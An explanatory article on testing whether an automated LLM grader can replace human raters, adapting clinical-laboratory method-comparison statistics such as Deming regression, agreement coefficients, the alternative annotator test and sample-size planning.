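# Testing whether an automated grader can replace human raters: Deming regression and the joint test of intercept and slope

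## What it means for a grader to stand in for human raters

A grader, also called an autograder or LLM-as-judge, is a large language model (LLM) that scores the outputs of other AI models in place of a human. Anyone who wants to use one has to know whether its scores can replace human scores. Clinical laboratories have long faced a similar question. Before a laboratory replaces an established blood test with a new one, it runs both on the same samples and fits a straight line to the pairs of results. If the tests agreed perfectly, the line would have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Deming regression is one way to fit the line when both measurements contain random error, and a joint test checks whether the data are compatible with both values at once.

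### Why safety evaluations use graders

Safety evaluations measure how often, or how severely, a model does something harmful, such as helping a user plan a cyberattack. The responses are mostly free text, so there is no answer key to match them against and someone has to read them. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* says that evaluators turned to automated graders because human grading is slow and expensive and the number of evaluations kept growing. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes automated grading as a common way to evaluate safety.

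Automated graders are much faster and cheaper than human raters. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, 2026) compared graders with nonexpert humans on school essays and specialised biology answers. The best grader came closer to the expert scores than the nonexperts did on the essays, and about as close on the biology, using less than a thousandth of the time and money. The nonexpert scores came from a pilot with three people per task, so the accuracy result is tentative, but the savings hardly depend on the size of the pilot.

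A grader usually produces a rubric score. A rubric is a written scoring guide that sets out the task, the scale and what each point on the scale means. A rubric score is the number a rater assigns to one item by following the rubric, where an item is one output that both humans and the grader score. The scales vary. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) has raters judge perceived harm on a 7-point scale. *Chain of Risk* (2026) uses a severity scale from 1 to 5 and treats 4 or above as unsafe. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), an open-source evaluation tool, scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly a model showed some behaviour, and counts the behaviour as present from 7 upwards. Cut-offs like 4 and 7 are decision levels, meaning scores at which an item's classification changes. An error of half a point may be harmless in the middle of the scale but may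 change the headline result at a decision level.

### Errors that do not average out

Every rater makes some errors in both directions, which largely cancel when averaged over many items, but bias does not. The UK AI Security Institute lists several biases that studies have found in graders, including higher marks for models of the grader's own family and for longer answers. Some graders are simply lenient. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) found that five language models assessing the risk that merchants pose to payment companies gave scores that were on average 0.46 points above the consensus of 26 industry experts. That average does not show whether the models were equally lenient everywhere or very lenient on some scores and accurate on others.

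A good result on one task also doesn't show that a grader will be reliable on another. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes graders' reliability as mixed, with biases that may depend on the type of response, the scoring method and the domain. Dev and colleagues therefore urge benchmark developers to validate their graders against domain experts before using them.

Validating a grader against people requires choosing which people. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, took 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had each rated, and had one automated grader score them all. The grader's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. (Correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.) The crowdworkers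 do not seem to have been careless, since a single crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. They were rating something different from what the experts were rating. The experts also saw each other's first-round scores before rating again, which the crowdworkers did not, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the people and how much from the procedure. Narayanan does not claim that either panel is right.

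A grader's target needs to be defined in terms of specific human raters. The true score of an item is the average score it would get from the whole intended population of raters. For a harm score, that population might be biosecurity specialists or ordinary chatbot users. Whoever designs the evaluation has to choose the population, because the choice can't be determined from statistics computed afterwards.

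Nobody can observe a true score, because that would require asking the whole population. An evaluation has only a few ratings per item, perhaps the mean of five, as in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*. Averaging five ratings reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Dev and colleagues treat averaged expert grades as the ground truth, as most studies do, but they also warn that human graders make mistakes and that their labels should be used with caution as a gold standard. When an automated grader's score differs from a human score, some of the difference comes from error in the human score.

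### The laboratory version of the problem

An assay is a laboratory test that measures how much of a substance a sample contains. Before a laboratory replaces an established assay with a new one, it compares the two, because an undetected difference would shift patients' results after the switch. *Design and Validation of a Sensitive Multisteroid LC-MS/MS Assay* calls this comparison mandatory. In AI evaluation, the items correspond to the samples, the grader to the new assay, and the human raters to the established assay.

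Hawkins and Kraker (2025), in *Precision Profile Weighted Deming Regression for Methods Comparison*, write the relationship between two assays as a pair of equations. With the names changed to fit graders, they are:

human score = true score + random error

grader score = intercept + slope × true score + random error

The intercept is the score the grader would give, on average, to an item whose true score is 0. The slope is how much the grader's average rises when the true score rises by one point. If the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1, the line relating grader scores to human scores is the identity line, and the grader's average equals the true score all along the scale.

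A grader can be biased relative to human raters in two ways, which Magari, in *Evaluating Agreement between Two Analytical Methods in Clinical Chemistry*, calls constant and proportional bias in laboratory methods. Constant bias is an error of the same size at every score, such as adding half a point to everything, and it moves the intercept away from 0. Proportional bias is an error that grows or shrinks with the score, and it moves the slope away from 1.

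The biases from the intercept and the slope add together, and their sum at a decision level is what matters in practice. Westgard QC's *The Comparison of Methods Experiment*, a guide for laboratory staff, describes a cholesterol test with an intercept of 2.0 and a slope of 1.03. At a decision level of 200 mg/dL, the new test reads 2.0 + 1.03 × 200 = 208, which is 8 too high, and 6 of that 8 comes from the slope, even though it looks very close to 1. In a comparison of two vitamin D assays that Hawkins and Kraker analysed, the biases had opposite signs, with an intercept of −3.955 and a slope of 1.105. At 12 ng/mL, a common medical decision level for vitamin D, the new assay reads about 9.3, a serious shortfall. Near 38 ng/mL the two biases cancel, so a laboratory whose samples all lay around that level would have seen nothing wrong.

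Westgard QC distinguishes a reference method, whose correctness is well documented, from a comparative method, whose correctness is not. If a new test disagrees with a reference method, the laboratory attributes the difference to the new test. If it disagrees with a comparative method, the laboratory must find out which is wrong. Raters drawn at random from the intended population act as a reference method with respect to bias, because the true score is defined as that population's average. Substitutes chosen for convenience are only a comparative method. For example, if the intended raters are specialists and the evaluation used crowdworkers, a fitted line far from identity may be due to error in either the grader or the crowdworkers.

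### Standard errors, confidence intervals and p-values

The vitamin D slope of 1.105 comes from one set of samples, and another set would have given a slightly different number. The standard error, here 0.024, estimates how much the slope typically varies from one such set to the next. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that contains the true value in 95% of repeated studies. It often extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, and here it runs from 1.058 to 1.152. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from a hypothesised value as the one observed, if that hypothesis were true. The slope is more than four standard errors from 1, and if the true slope were 1, fewer than one study in ten thousand would produce a gap that large. A small p-value is evidence against the hypothesis, but it is not the probability that the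 hypothesis is true.

Laboratories commonly conclude that two assays agree when the interval for the intercept contains 0 and the interval for the slope contains 1. *Evaluation of Analytical Performances of Magnetic Force-Assisted Electrochemical Sandwich Immunoassay* reports a typical success, for a new test of a cancer marker on 131 samples. The slope was 0.9985 (interval 0.9798 to 1.017) and the intercept was −0.19 (interval −0.72 to 0.33). The slope result is persuasive because its interval is narrow, which leaves little room for a proportional error above about 2%. A careless study with ten samples might get an interval from 0.6 to 1.4, which also contains 1 but would be almost no evidence of agreement.

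### Grader A and grader B

Suppose an evaluation scores harm from 0 (harmless) to 10. The items' true scores have a mean of 5 and a variance of 4. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so true scores typically lie about 2 points from 5. Human scores equal the true score plus a random error with variance 1. Two automated graders each have a random error variance of 0.5, so their scores vary less randomly than the human scores.

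Grader A is unbiased, so its line is the identity line. Grader B gives 1.5 + 0.7 × true score on average. It has a constant bias of +1.5 and a proportional bias that subtracts 0.3 for every point of true score.

| True score | Grader A's average | Grader B's average | Grader B's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.6 | +0.6 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 7 | 7.0 | 6.4 | −0.6 |
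| 9 | 9.0 | 7.8 | −1.2 |

Averaged over all the items, grader B's error is exactly zero, because 1.5 + 0.7 × 5 = 5. Its overstatement of mild outputs cancels its understatement of severe ones. This pattern is especially bad for a safety evaluation, which is meant to find the severe outputs. Suppose that 7 is the decision level and that true scores follow a bell curve. About 16% of the items then have a true score of 7 or more. Grader A scores 17% of items at 7 or more, slightly too many because of its random error, and grader B scores 10% of them that high.

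The zero average also depends on this particular set of items. If a more dangerous model's outputs had a mean true score of 7, Grader B would give them an average of 6.4, and the measured gap between the two models would be 1.4 points instead of 2.

Automated graders can score close to human raters and still push scores towards the middle of the scale. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026), language models scored 597 clock drawings from a dementia screening test on a scale from 0 to 5. The best of these models, GPT-5, came within one point of the human score 92% of the time. Yet all the model families tended to give a 1 to drawings that deserved 0 and a 4 to drawings that deserved 5. GPT-5 still did this after being shown thirty scored examples from across the scale. Any error at the ends of a scale has to be inward, but the best purpose-trained image models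 closely reproduced the distribution of human scores on the same drawings, so the scale cannot be the whole explanation.

*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) also describes grader bias with an offset and a slope, and expects them to be near 0 and 1 for a well-calibrated grader. But it reverses the direction of the line, predicting the reference score from the grader's score. Ignoring random error, this changes grader B's slope from 0.7 to 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The paper associates compression towards the middle with slopes well below 1, which fits a line from true score to grader score, not the line it uses. Published slopes are directly comparable only if they have the same scores on the same axes.

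Whether a validation study would detect grader B's errors depends on what it computes. A comparison of averages would find nothing, because the average error is zero. Many studies rely on correlation, which *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes as a measure of relative ordering, separate from agreement on the values themselves, and grader B's averages are in perfect order. Gupta and colleagues chose their grader by rank correlation with 40 hand-labelled transcripts, but they also looked separately at the lowest and highest scores, reasoning that an evaluation with a cut-off depends most on those. *Chain of Risk* concludes from correlation and agreement figures that its graders are a reliable proxy for human safety judgments, a conclusion broad enough to cover many uses. Grader B would work for picking out the worst outputs for a human to read. It would give the right average for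 items like these, but the wrong count of outputs above 7. Which checks would detect grader B's errors, and which of these uses would passing each check justify?

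## What the usual agreement measures show and miss

Most validation studies summarise a grader's agreement with humans in one or two numbers. The table below gives the common measures for graders A and B, for a version of grader A with 2 points added to every score, and for a second human rater with the same error variance as the first. The values assume a very large set of items, each scored by one human, and ignore the limits of the 0–10 scale.

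| Measure | Grader A | Grader A plus 2 | Grader B | Second human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Cohen's kappa (scores rounded to whole points) | 0.21 | −0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
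| Mean absolute error | 0.98 | 2.05 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| Mean difference | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bland-Altman limits | −2.4 to 2.4 | −0.4 to 4.4 | −2.7 to 2.7 | −2.8 to 2.8 |
| Alternative annotator test: chance of doing at least as well as a human | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Several measures show a problem with the grader whose scores have 2 points added. But Grader B, which understates severe outputs by more than a point, looks about as good as a second human on almost every row.

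### Correlation

For human scores h and grader scores g, with averages h̄ and ḡ, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(h − h̄)(g − ḡ) / √[Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(g − ḡ)²]

The correlation formula uses only each score's distance from that rater's average, so adding 2 points to every grader score doesn't change the correlation. The formula also divides by the spread of the scores, so multiplying all of grader A's scores by 0.7 would leave the correlation at 0.84. Grader B's correlation drops to 0.80 only because its random error didn't shrink along with the rest of its score. Two unbiased human raters also correlate at 0.80, so we can't tell from that number whether a grader compresses the scale or just has ordinary noise.

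Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores, so it ignores any distortion that keeps the items in the same order. In *Quantify unmet medical need across the disease landscape*, a language model's ratings of diseases had Spearman correlations of 0.82 and 0.85 with expert ratings on two criteria, healthy years lost and mortality. There was still a systematic shift on both criteria according to a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one set of ratings tends to lie above the other.

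A correlation also depends on how many humans' ratings are averaged into each human score. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), five language models rated answers to everyday questions in Indian languages. On one rubric, task quality, the models correlated at 0.418 with individual human raters and at 0.519 with the average of three. The humans correlated with one another at 0.474, so the models fall below the human level on the first figure and above it on the second. Grader B's correlation would likewise rise from 0.80 to 0.87 against the average of five humans.

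One remedy, used in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), is to count the grader as another rater and compare all raters in pairs. Mukherjee and colleagues instead hold out one human, then compare that person's scores and the grader's with the average of the other humans' scores. Both methods measure the grader and the human against the same target.

### Kappa and the intraclass correlation

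Cohen's kappa counts exact matches and corrects for luck:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items that both raters score the same. Pₑ is the share that would match by chance, given how often each rater uses each score. A constant shift lowers kappa sharply, and 2 extra points bring grader A down to chance level. But on an eleven-point scale even the second human reaches a kappa of only 0.17, because a one-point miss counts as much as an eight-point miss.

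Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With quadratic weights, the most common choice for rubric scores, it is

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared difference between paired scores) / (average squared difference if the scores were paired at random)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) comes from a different starting point, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items:

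ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + residual variance)

Rater variance here means the difference between the raters' averages. The absolute-agreement version of the ICC includes it, and the consistency version leaves it out. With one human, one grader and many items, the absolute-agreement ICC and quadratic-weighted kappa come to the same thing:

2 × covariance / [human variance + grader variance + (mean difference)²]

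The covariance is the average of (h − h̄)(g − ḡ). A constant shift lowers the result because it increases the squared mean difference. Compression lowers it too, because the covariance falls by a larger proportion than the sum of the variances does.

Studies that report an ICC should say which version they used. *ChatGPT for Automated Grading of Short Answer Questions in Mechanical Ventilation* (Jade and Yartsev, 2025) compared ChatGPT's marks with an expert's on 557 answers from a postgraduate medical course. ChatGPT's marks averaged 1.34 points lower on a 10-point scale. The ICC was 0.27 for consistency and 0.20 for absolute agreement. Agreement was poor on both versions, but the choice of version would change the conclusion for grader A plus 2, whose ICC is 0.84 for consistency and 0.59 for absolute agreement.

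These coefficients fall when a grader is biased, but they don't identify the bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had language models score 977 essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest averaged 189 below. The paper points out that no one could tell from a weighted kappa of 0.30 whether a model was the lenient one or the harsh one. Similarly, a value of 0.75 would not show that grader B's problem is compression, because a small constant shift or some extra random error could produce the same number. Each of these three problems would need a different fix.

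### Mean absolute error and Bland-Altman limits

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap between the two scores, Σ|g − h| / n for n items. It is easy to interpret because it is in points. A constant shift raises it noticeably, but compression may not. Grader B's MAE is 1.09, smaller than the second human's 1.13, because its lower random error more than offsets its bias.

Reporting the mean difference next to the MAE helps reveal constant bias. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an MAE of 27.7 and a mean difference of +23.0 for one small model, LLaMA-3-8B, so most of that model's error was leniency. Qwen2.5-7B had an MAE of 18.6 and a mean difference of +9.5, so leniency accounts for a smaller share of its error.

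A Bland-Altman plot puts the average of the two scores for each item on the horizontal axis and their difference on the vertical axis. The limits of agreement are

mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

and contain about 95% of the differences if these follow a bell curve. Jade and Yartsev's table gives limits of −5.2 and 2.5, so ChatGPT's mark for a single answer could easily have been 5 points too low. Silveira, Vieira and Siqueira (2024), in *Is the Bland-Altman plot method useful without inferences*, warn that readers often take it as a sign of agreement when most points lie inside the limits. Most points always do, however badly the two methods agree. What matters is whether the limits are narrow enough for the purpose, and the plot can't settle that.

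If a grader compresses the scale, the points on a Bland-Altman plot tend to slope downwards, and some studies test for such a slope. *Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies* found no significant proportional bias this way for GPT-5 (p = 0.57) or Claude Sonnet 4 (p = 0.65). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the slope depends on which set of scores has the larger total variance, including random error. If grader B had an error variance of about 3 instead of 0.5, its scores would vary as much as the human scores, and the plot would be level despite a true slope of 0.7. In the medical education study, GPT-5's scores had a standard deviation of 2.02 and the human scores 2.00, so the test had little chance of detecting a proportional bias. The test can also indicate bias where there is none. Grader A is unbiased, but its points would slope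 slightly downwards because it has less random error than the humans. Silveira and colleagues use nearly the same axes to test whether two methods have equal random error.

### The alternative annotator test

All of these measures leave open how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no answer, usually shortened to alt-test. It asks whether the grader represents a group of humans at least as well as one of its own members does, after an allowance for the grader's lower cost. For numerical scores it works as follows:

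1. At least three humans score the same items, ideally 50 to 100 of them, and so does the grader.
2. Set one human aside. For each item, measure how far the grader's score is from the remaining humans' scores, using the root mean squared difference, and do the same for the human set aside. Whichever is closer wins the item, and a tie counts as a win for both.
3. Let ρᶠ be the share of items the grader wins and ρʰ the share the human wins. Use a one-sided paired t-test to check whether ρᶠ is greater than ρʰ − ε. The allowance ε reflects the grader's lower cost, and Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the humans are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
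4. Repeat this for each human and correct the p-values for multiple testing. The grader passes if it wins its comparison with at least half of the humans.

The average of ρᶠ over the humans is the last row of the table. It also serves to compare graders with one another.

Whether a model passes depends heavily on ε. When Calderon and colleagues tested several models on ten datasets, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with ε above 0.3, and nearly every model failed with ε below 0.05. The suggested values lie between these extremes, where the result is most debatable.

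A grader with a constant shift of 2 points would fail the test, since it does at least as well as a human on only 19% of items. Grader B does so on 52%, so it would pass given enough items, even with ε set to 0. On items with a true score of 9, that share falls to 37%, but those items are rare and the test weights all items equally.

Calderon and colleagues found a real case of this. Three experts had rated news summaries for consistency with the source article and given the top score, 5, in 89% of cases. Mistral-7B, a small model, also gave mostly 5s and had an advantage probability of 0.87. Stronger models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time and had advantage probabilities around 0.45. Yet across all the criteria in that dataset, Mistral's Pearson correlation with the experts was just 0.12. Mistral did well on the alt-test because it scored at the right level, which correlation ignores.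 But a grader that rates almost every summary as consistent is of little use for finding the inconsistent ones. They suggest reweighting the items when one score dominates, which makes sense for safety evaluations too, where most outputs may be harmless.

### How researchers validate graders in practice

Fewer than 8% of text-generation studies that used an automated grader explicitly validated it against human judgment, according to an analysis cited in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026). The studies that do validate their graders differ widely in what they measure.

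RAND's comparison of grading methods relied on MAE, normalised so that benchmarks with different scales could be compared. Dev and colleagues used 235 school essays, 48 answers about biology techniques, transcripts of AI agents trying to order DNA, and 596 responses from HarmBench, a benchmark that tests whether models carry out harmful requests. Three humans rated each HarmBench response 0 or 1, and the study summed their ratings into a score from 0 to 3. With a single rubric prompt, GPT-4.1 had a normalised MAE of 0.098 on HarmBench, against 0.346 for Prometheus, an older model trained specifically for grading. GPT-4.1's figures were 0.134 on the essays, 0.120 on the biology answers and 0.038 on the DNA transcripts. The study also plots each grader's percentage bias. Error and bias together would reveal a constant shift, but they would not reveal the problem with grader B, whose bias is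 zero and whose error is about the size of a human's.

*Judge's Verdict* combines correlation with kappa. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA tested 54 language models on 1,994 answers to factual questions. Three trained annotators had scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. A model first had to reach a Pearson correlation of 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 did. The second step compared the model's kappa with the kappa among the humans, which averaged 0.801. A model failed this step if its kappa was one standard deviation or more below the human average. Twenty-seven models passed both steps.

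The paper motivates the second step with a hypothetical model that scores 0.3 points too low throughout and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45, which is a good reason not to rely on correlation alone. The pass mark is less solid, because its standard deviation comes from just three numbers, one for each pair of annotators. The pass mark becomes very strict if all three pairs happen to agree to a similar degree, and lax if one annotator is unusual.

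In an October 2026 study, Vaugrante and Hagendorff combined ten models, three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales into 120 grader designs. They ran each design on 521 sentences of varying toxicity, which fifteen people had each rated from 1 to 7. The study reports the mean difference, the MAE and Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement coefficient similar to weighted kappa that allows any number of raters.

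The toxicity graders' average absolute bias was 0.16 points, compared with 0.82 and 1.03 for two widely used toxicity classifiers. Changing the rating scale alone could move a grader's bias by as much as 0.93 points, mostly because graders overrated toxicity on a scale from −3 to 3. Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that most graders are reliable. Their results support this for estimating average toxicity over similar sentences, but less so for rating individual sentences, because 83% of the toxicity designs had an MAE above 0.5, several times the typical bias. The graders' alpha ranged from 0.91 to 0.94 depending on the prompt, compared with 0.68 among the human raters, but the graders had an easier target, the average rating of fifteen people.

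### Which uses need which kind of agreement

**Ranking systems.** A grader used to find the safest of several models only has to put their average scores in the right order. A shift that affects all the models equally doesn't change the order, and compression shrinks the gaps without reversing them. Correlation is therefore a reasonable check, preferably on the models' averages rather than on single items. *GPT-4 shows comparable performance to human examiners in ranking open-text answers* (Al Zubaer, Granitzer and colleagues, 2025) found that replacing a human examiner with GPT-4 did not reduce the examiners' reliability in ranking economics answers.

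A grader can rank systems wrongly if its bias differs between them. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), the grader's scores were 0.33 points above the human scores for work produced with GPT models and 0.15 above for work produced with Claude models. The difference of 0.18 was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but if it is real, it could reverse the order of two systems with similar scores.

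A grader can also rank items correctly but misjudge the size of the gap between them. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared a grader with one human on 20 pairs of code samples, each pair showing the same code before and after a language model cleaned it up. Both preferred the cleaned-up version almost every time, but the improvement was 2.8 times larger in the grader's scores than in the human's. With only one human rater, it is hard to tell which of them was wrong.

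**Estimating an average.** If the goal is to estimate the average harm of a model's outputs, the relevant measure is the mean difference, with its confidence interval. In *General-purpose and medically adapted large language models versus oncologist consensus*, three oncologists gave videos about cancer immunotherapy an average of 51.6 on a scale for the quality of health information. ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude both averaged 50.7, MedGemma 62.5 and Gemini 64.6. ChatGPT-5.5 or Claude might be adequate for estimating the average quality of similar videos if the whole confidence interval for its mean difference lies within the equivalence margin, which is the largest acceptable bias. As with grader B, a mean difference near zero might not hold for a different set of videos.

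When a grader's scores are compared with a threshold, its bias near that threshold matters most. In the running example, 16% of all items are truly harmful. Grader A plus 2 would flag 50% of items as harmful and grader B would flag 10%, although the two graders' correlations with the human scores are almost the same.

Agreement on the full scale doesn't guarantee agreement on which side of a cutoff an item falls. *RECITE* (2026) compared a GPT-4o grader with ten experts on proposed eligibility criteria for clinical trials. On a scale from 0 to 4, the grader's quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.69, within the range of 0.53 to 0.82 that the experts reached among themselves. On yes-or-no judgments its kappa was only 0.29, though this figure is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.29. Even so, the 0.69 isn't enough to conclude that the grader is fit for pass-or-fail decisions. Those need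 a check at the threshold, for example the share of harmful outputs that the grader catches (sensitivity) and the share of harmless ones that it clears (specificity).

**Replacing individual ratings** is the most demanding use, because errors on different items no longer cancel. MAE, Bland-Altman limits and the absolute-agreement ICC are all relevant, and the alt-test directly tests whether a grader can stand in for a human rater. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, uses the alt-test as its main criterion. It also reports correlations and MAE on 45 solutions that three reviewers each graded without knowing who wrote them. But grader B would pass the alt-test too, so if individual scores at the top of the scale matter, the evaluation also has to estimate how the grader's bias changes with the true score.

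### How close published studies come to a joint test

Estimating that change requires fitting a line, and comparing the line with identity requires testing whether its intercept is 0 and its slope is 1. Searches of preprints and the medical literature up to December 2026 found no published validation of an AI grader that tested the two jointly using Deming regression, although several studies come close.

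The simplest approach is to compare the spread of the two sets of scores. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) had 18 language models score essays and found that all of them compressed the scale. The median model's scores had 0.62 times the spread of the human scores. One model, Kimi-K2.6, compressed the scale despite a mean difference of only −0.01, which makes it a real counterpart of grader B. However, random error widens both sets of scores, so the spread ratio generally differs from the slope. Grader B's slope is 0.7, but with an error variance of 3, its spread ratio would be about 1.

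*LLM Judges as Raters* examined bias along the scale and found that, on average, its language models scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Sorting items by an imperfect human score can produce this apparent compression even when a grader is unbiased. In the running example, items that a human scored 9 have an average true score of 8.2, because human error raised some of them to 9. Grader A would give these items 8.2 on average and so seem 0.8 points too harsh. To avoid this problem, *LLM Judges as Raters* used a second collection of essays with two independent human ratings. It sorted the essays by the first rating and measured the models' bias against the second, whose errors had no influence on the sorting.

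Mukherjee and colleagues plotted the models' scores against the average of three humans, with the identity line and an ordinary least-squares fit. The fitted lines were much flatter than the identity line on the two more subjective rubrics. But least squares treats the human average as exact, so some of that flatness comes from error in the human scores, and the plots don't include a test of the intercept and slope.

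The full procedure has been used outside AI. Silveira and colleagues fit a Deming regression and use a bootstrap, which refits the line to many resampled versions of the data, to draw an ellipse of plausible intercept and slope pairs. They reject agreement if the pair for the identity line lies outside the ellipse. One of their datasets compares 88 anaesthetists' ratings of their own skill with their colleagues' ratings of them. Another, from a laboratory, shows the same pattern as grader B. Two methods of measuring fat in 45 samples of human milk gave equal averages, but the test of the line rejected agreement because one method read too high at low values and too low at high values.

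## Collecting the paired ratings

Fitting such a line for an AI grader requires items that both the grader and human raters have scored. The study's planners choose which items to use and how many, how many humans rate each one, and how many times the grader scores it. They also have to keep these items separate from the ones they used to write the grader's prompt.

### Which items

The items should resemble the outputs that the grader will score in real use, because a grader can match humans on one kind of output but not another. Laboratory tests have the same problem. *EP09-A3* (2013), a guideline from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), describes two tests for parathyroid hormone that agree closely on patients with normal kidneys but may diverge markedly on dialysis patients. It asks manufacturers for a full-sized sample from each such group. An evaluation that covers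 both biology questions and cyberattack scripts might likewise need a full-sized sample of each.

The items' true scores also need to be spread out. If they all lie close together, random error hides the direction of the line, and many different slopes fit almost equally well. In a large sample, the standard error of the slope is approximately

standard error ≈ √{ [ (G + b²H) / V + GH / V² ] / n }

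where H and G are the error variances of the human and grader scores, b is the slope, V is the variance of the true scores and n is the number of items. A larger V helps in the same way as a larger n, and often costs less. A pilot study gives a rough value for V, which is the variance of the human scores minus H.

The table applies the formula to the running example, where H is 1 and G is 0.5. The last two columns give the number of items needed for a test at the 5% level to have a 90% chance (90% power) of detecting that the slope isn't 1.

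| True scores | V | Correlation, grader A | Correlation, grader B | Items to detect a slope of 0.7 | Items to detect a slope of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly between 3 and 7 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 170 | 1,900 |
| Mostly between 1 and 9 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 33 | 380 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 10 | 8.3 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 15 | 170 |

A random sample of a model's outputs may well look like the first row, with nearly all of them harmless and only a few severe. Adding items from the parts of the scale with few items can then save hundreds of ratings. This doesn't bias the fitted line, provided that the selection doesn't depend on the random errors in the scores.

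Adding extra items at the ends does raise the correlation, though. Grader B's correlation with the human scores is 0.89 when the items are spread evenly, higher than unbiased grader A's on the original items. The correlation from such a sample is therefore a poor guide to how well the grader will correlate with humans in ordinary use. The average error is also a poor guide unless the analysis weights the items back to their normal frequencies.

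One way to cover the scale is to sort the candidate items into bands by a preliminary score and draw from each band. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, collected 2,500 responses from 25 language models and had three automated graders score them. Contreras then selected 300 for human raters to score, drawing from the low, middle and high thirds of the graders' scores. A laboratory study of tests for the inflammation marker CRP, *Analytical performance of 17 commercially available point-of-care tests for CRP*, used ten bands, each holding a tenth of 961 earlier samples, and drew four samples from each.

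Drawing equally from bands that hold equal numbers of items guarantees some coverage of the ends but leaves the spread about the same. In the CRP study, half of the chosen samples were at 45 mg/L or below, although the top band began at 164. Bands of equal width, such as 0–2 and 2–4, would widen the spread.

Selecting items by score can introduce the same kind of bias as sorting by an imperfect human score. Items that grader A scored 9 have an average true score of about 8.6, so if the analysis reuses the scores used for selection, the grader will seem to overrate severe outputs and underrate mild ones. The CRP study remeasured its samples after choosing them. Rerunning the grader solves only part of the problem, because some of its errors are item-specific disagreement, which repeats on every run. It is safer to select with a different model's scores, or with an early human rating that the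 analysis then leaves out. Contreras largely avoided the problem by comparing averages for whole models, with the graders' averages taken over all 2,500 responses.

### How many items

Simundic (2016), in *Statistical analysis in method comparison studies part one*, recommends at least 40 patient samples and preferably 100. *Sample size, power and effect size revisited* explains that CLSI's guideline sets a minimum of 40 for a laboratory checking a test it is about to adopt and 100 for the test's manufacturer. Both numbers are for samples that cover the whole measuring range, and Simundic advises collecting more wherever a plot shows a gap. The guideline's current version, CLSI's *Measurement Procedure Comparison and Bias Estimation Using Patient Samples* (2018), covers numerical results but not ordinal ones. Rubric scores have features of both, so the laboratory sample sizes are only a starting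 point.

In the running example, a test with 40 items would detect grader B's slope of 0.7 about 95% of the time, but a slope of 0.9 only 18% of the time. Even with 100 items, the test would miss a slope of 0.9 more than half the time. A slope of 0.9 may still matter, because if the grader is right on average, it would score an item with a true score of 9 0.4 points too low.

In 1999 Kristian Linnet calculated how many samples a laboratory needs for Deming regression. Suppose two assays each have a typical error of 2% in the middle of their range, and the laboratory wants to detect a slope of 1.02 with 90% power. According to the table in *Sample size, power and effect size revisited*, the laboratory needs 5,104 samples if the highest value is 1.25 times the lowest, 567 if it is twice the lowest, and 108 if it is ten times. Passing and Bablok (1984) had also found, in *Comparison of several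 regression procedures for method comparison studies*, that reliability depends on the distribution of the samples and the precision of the methods as well as on the sample size.

Linnet's ratios don't apply directly to rubrics. Relabelling a 1–5 scale as 0–4 changes the ratio of the highest score to the lowest from 5 to infinity without changing the grader. The formula above avoids this problem by using the variance of the true scores.

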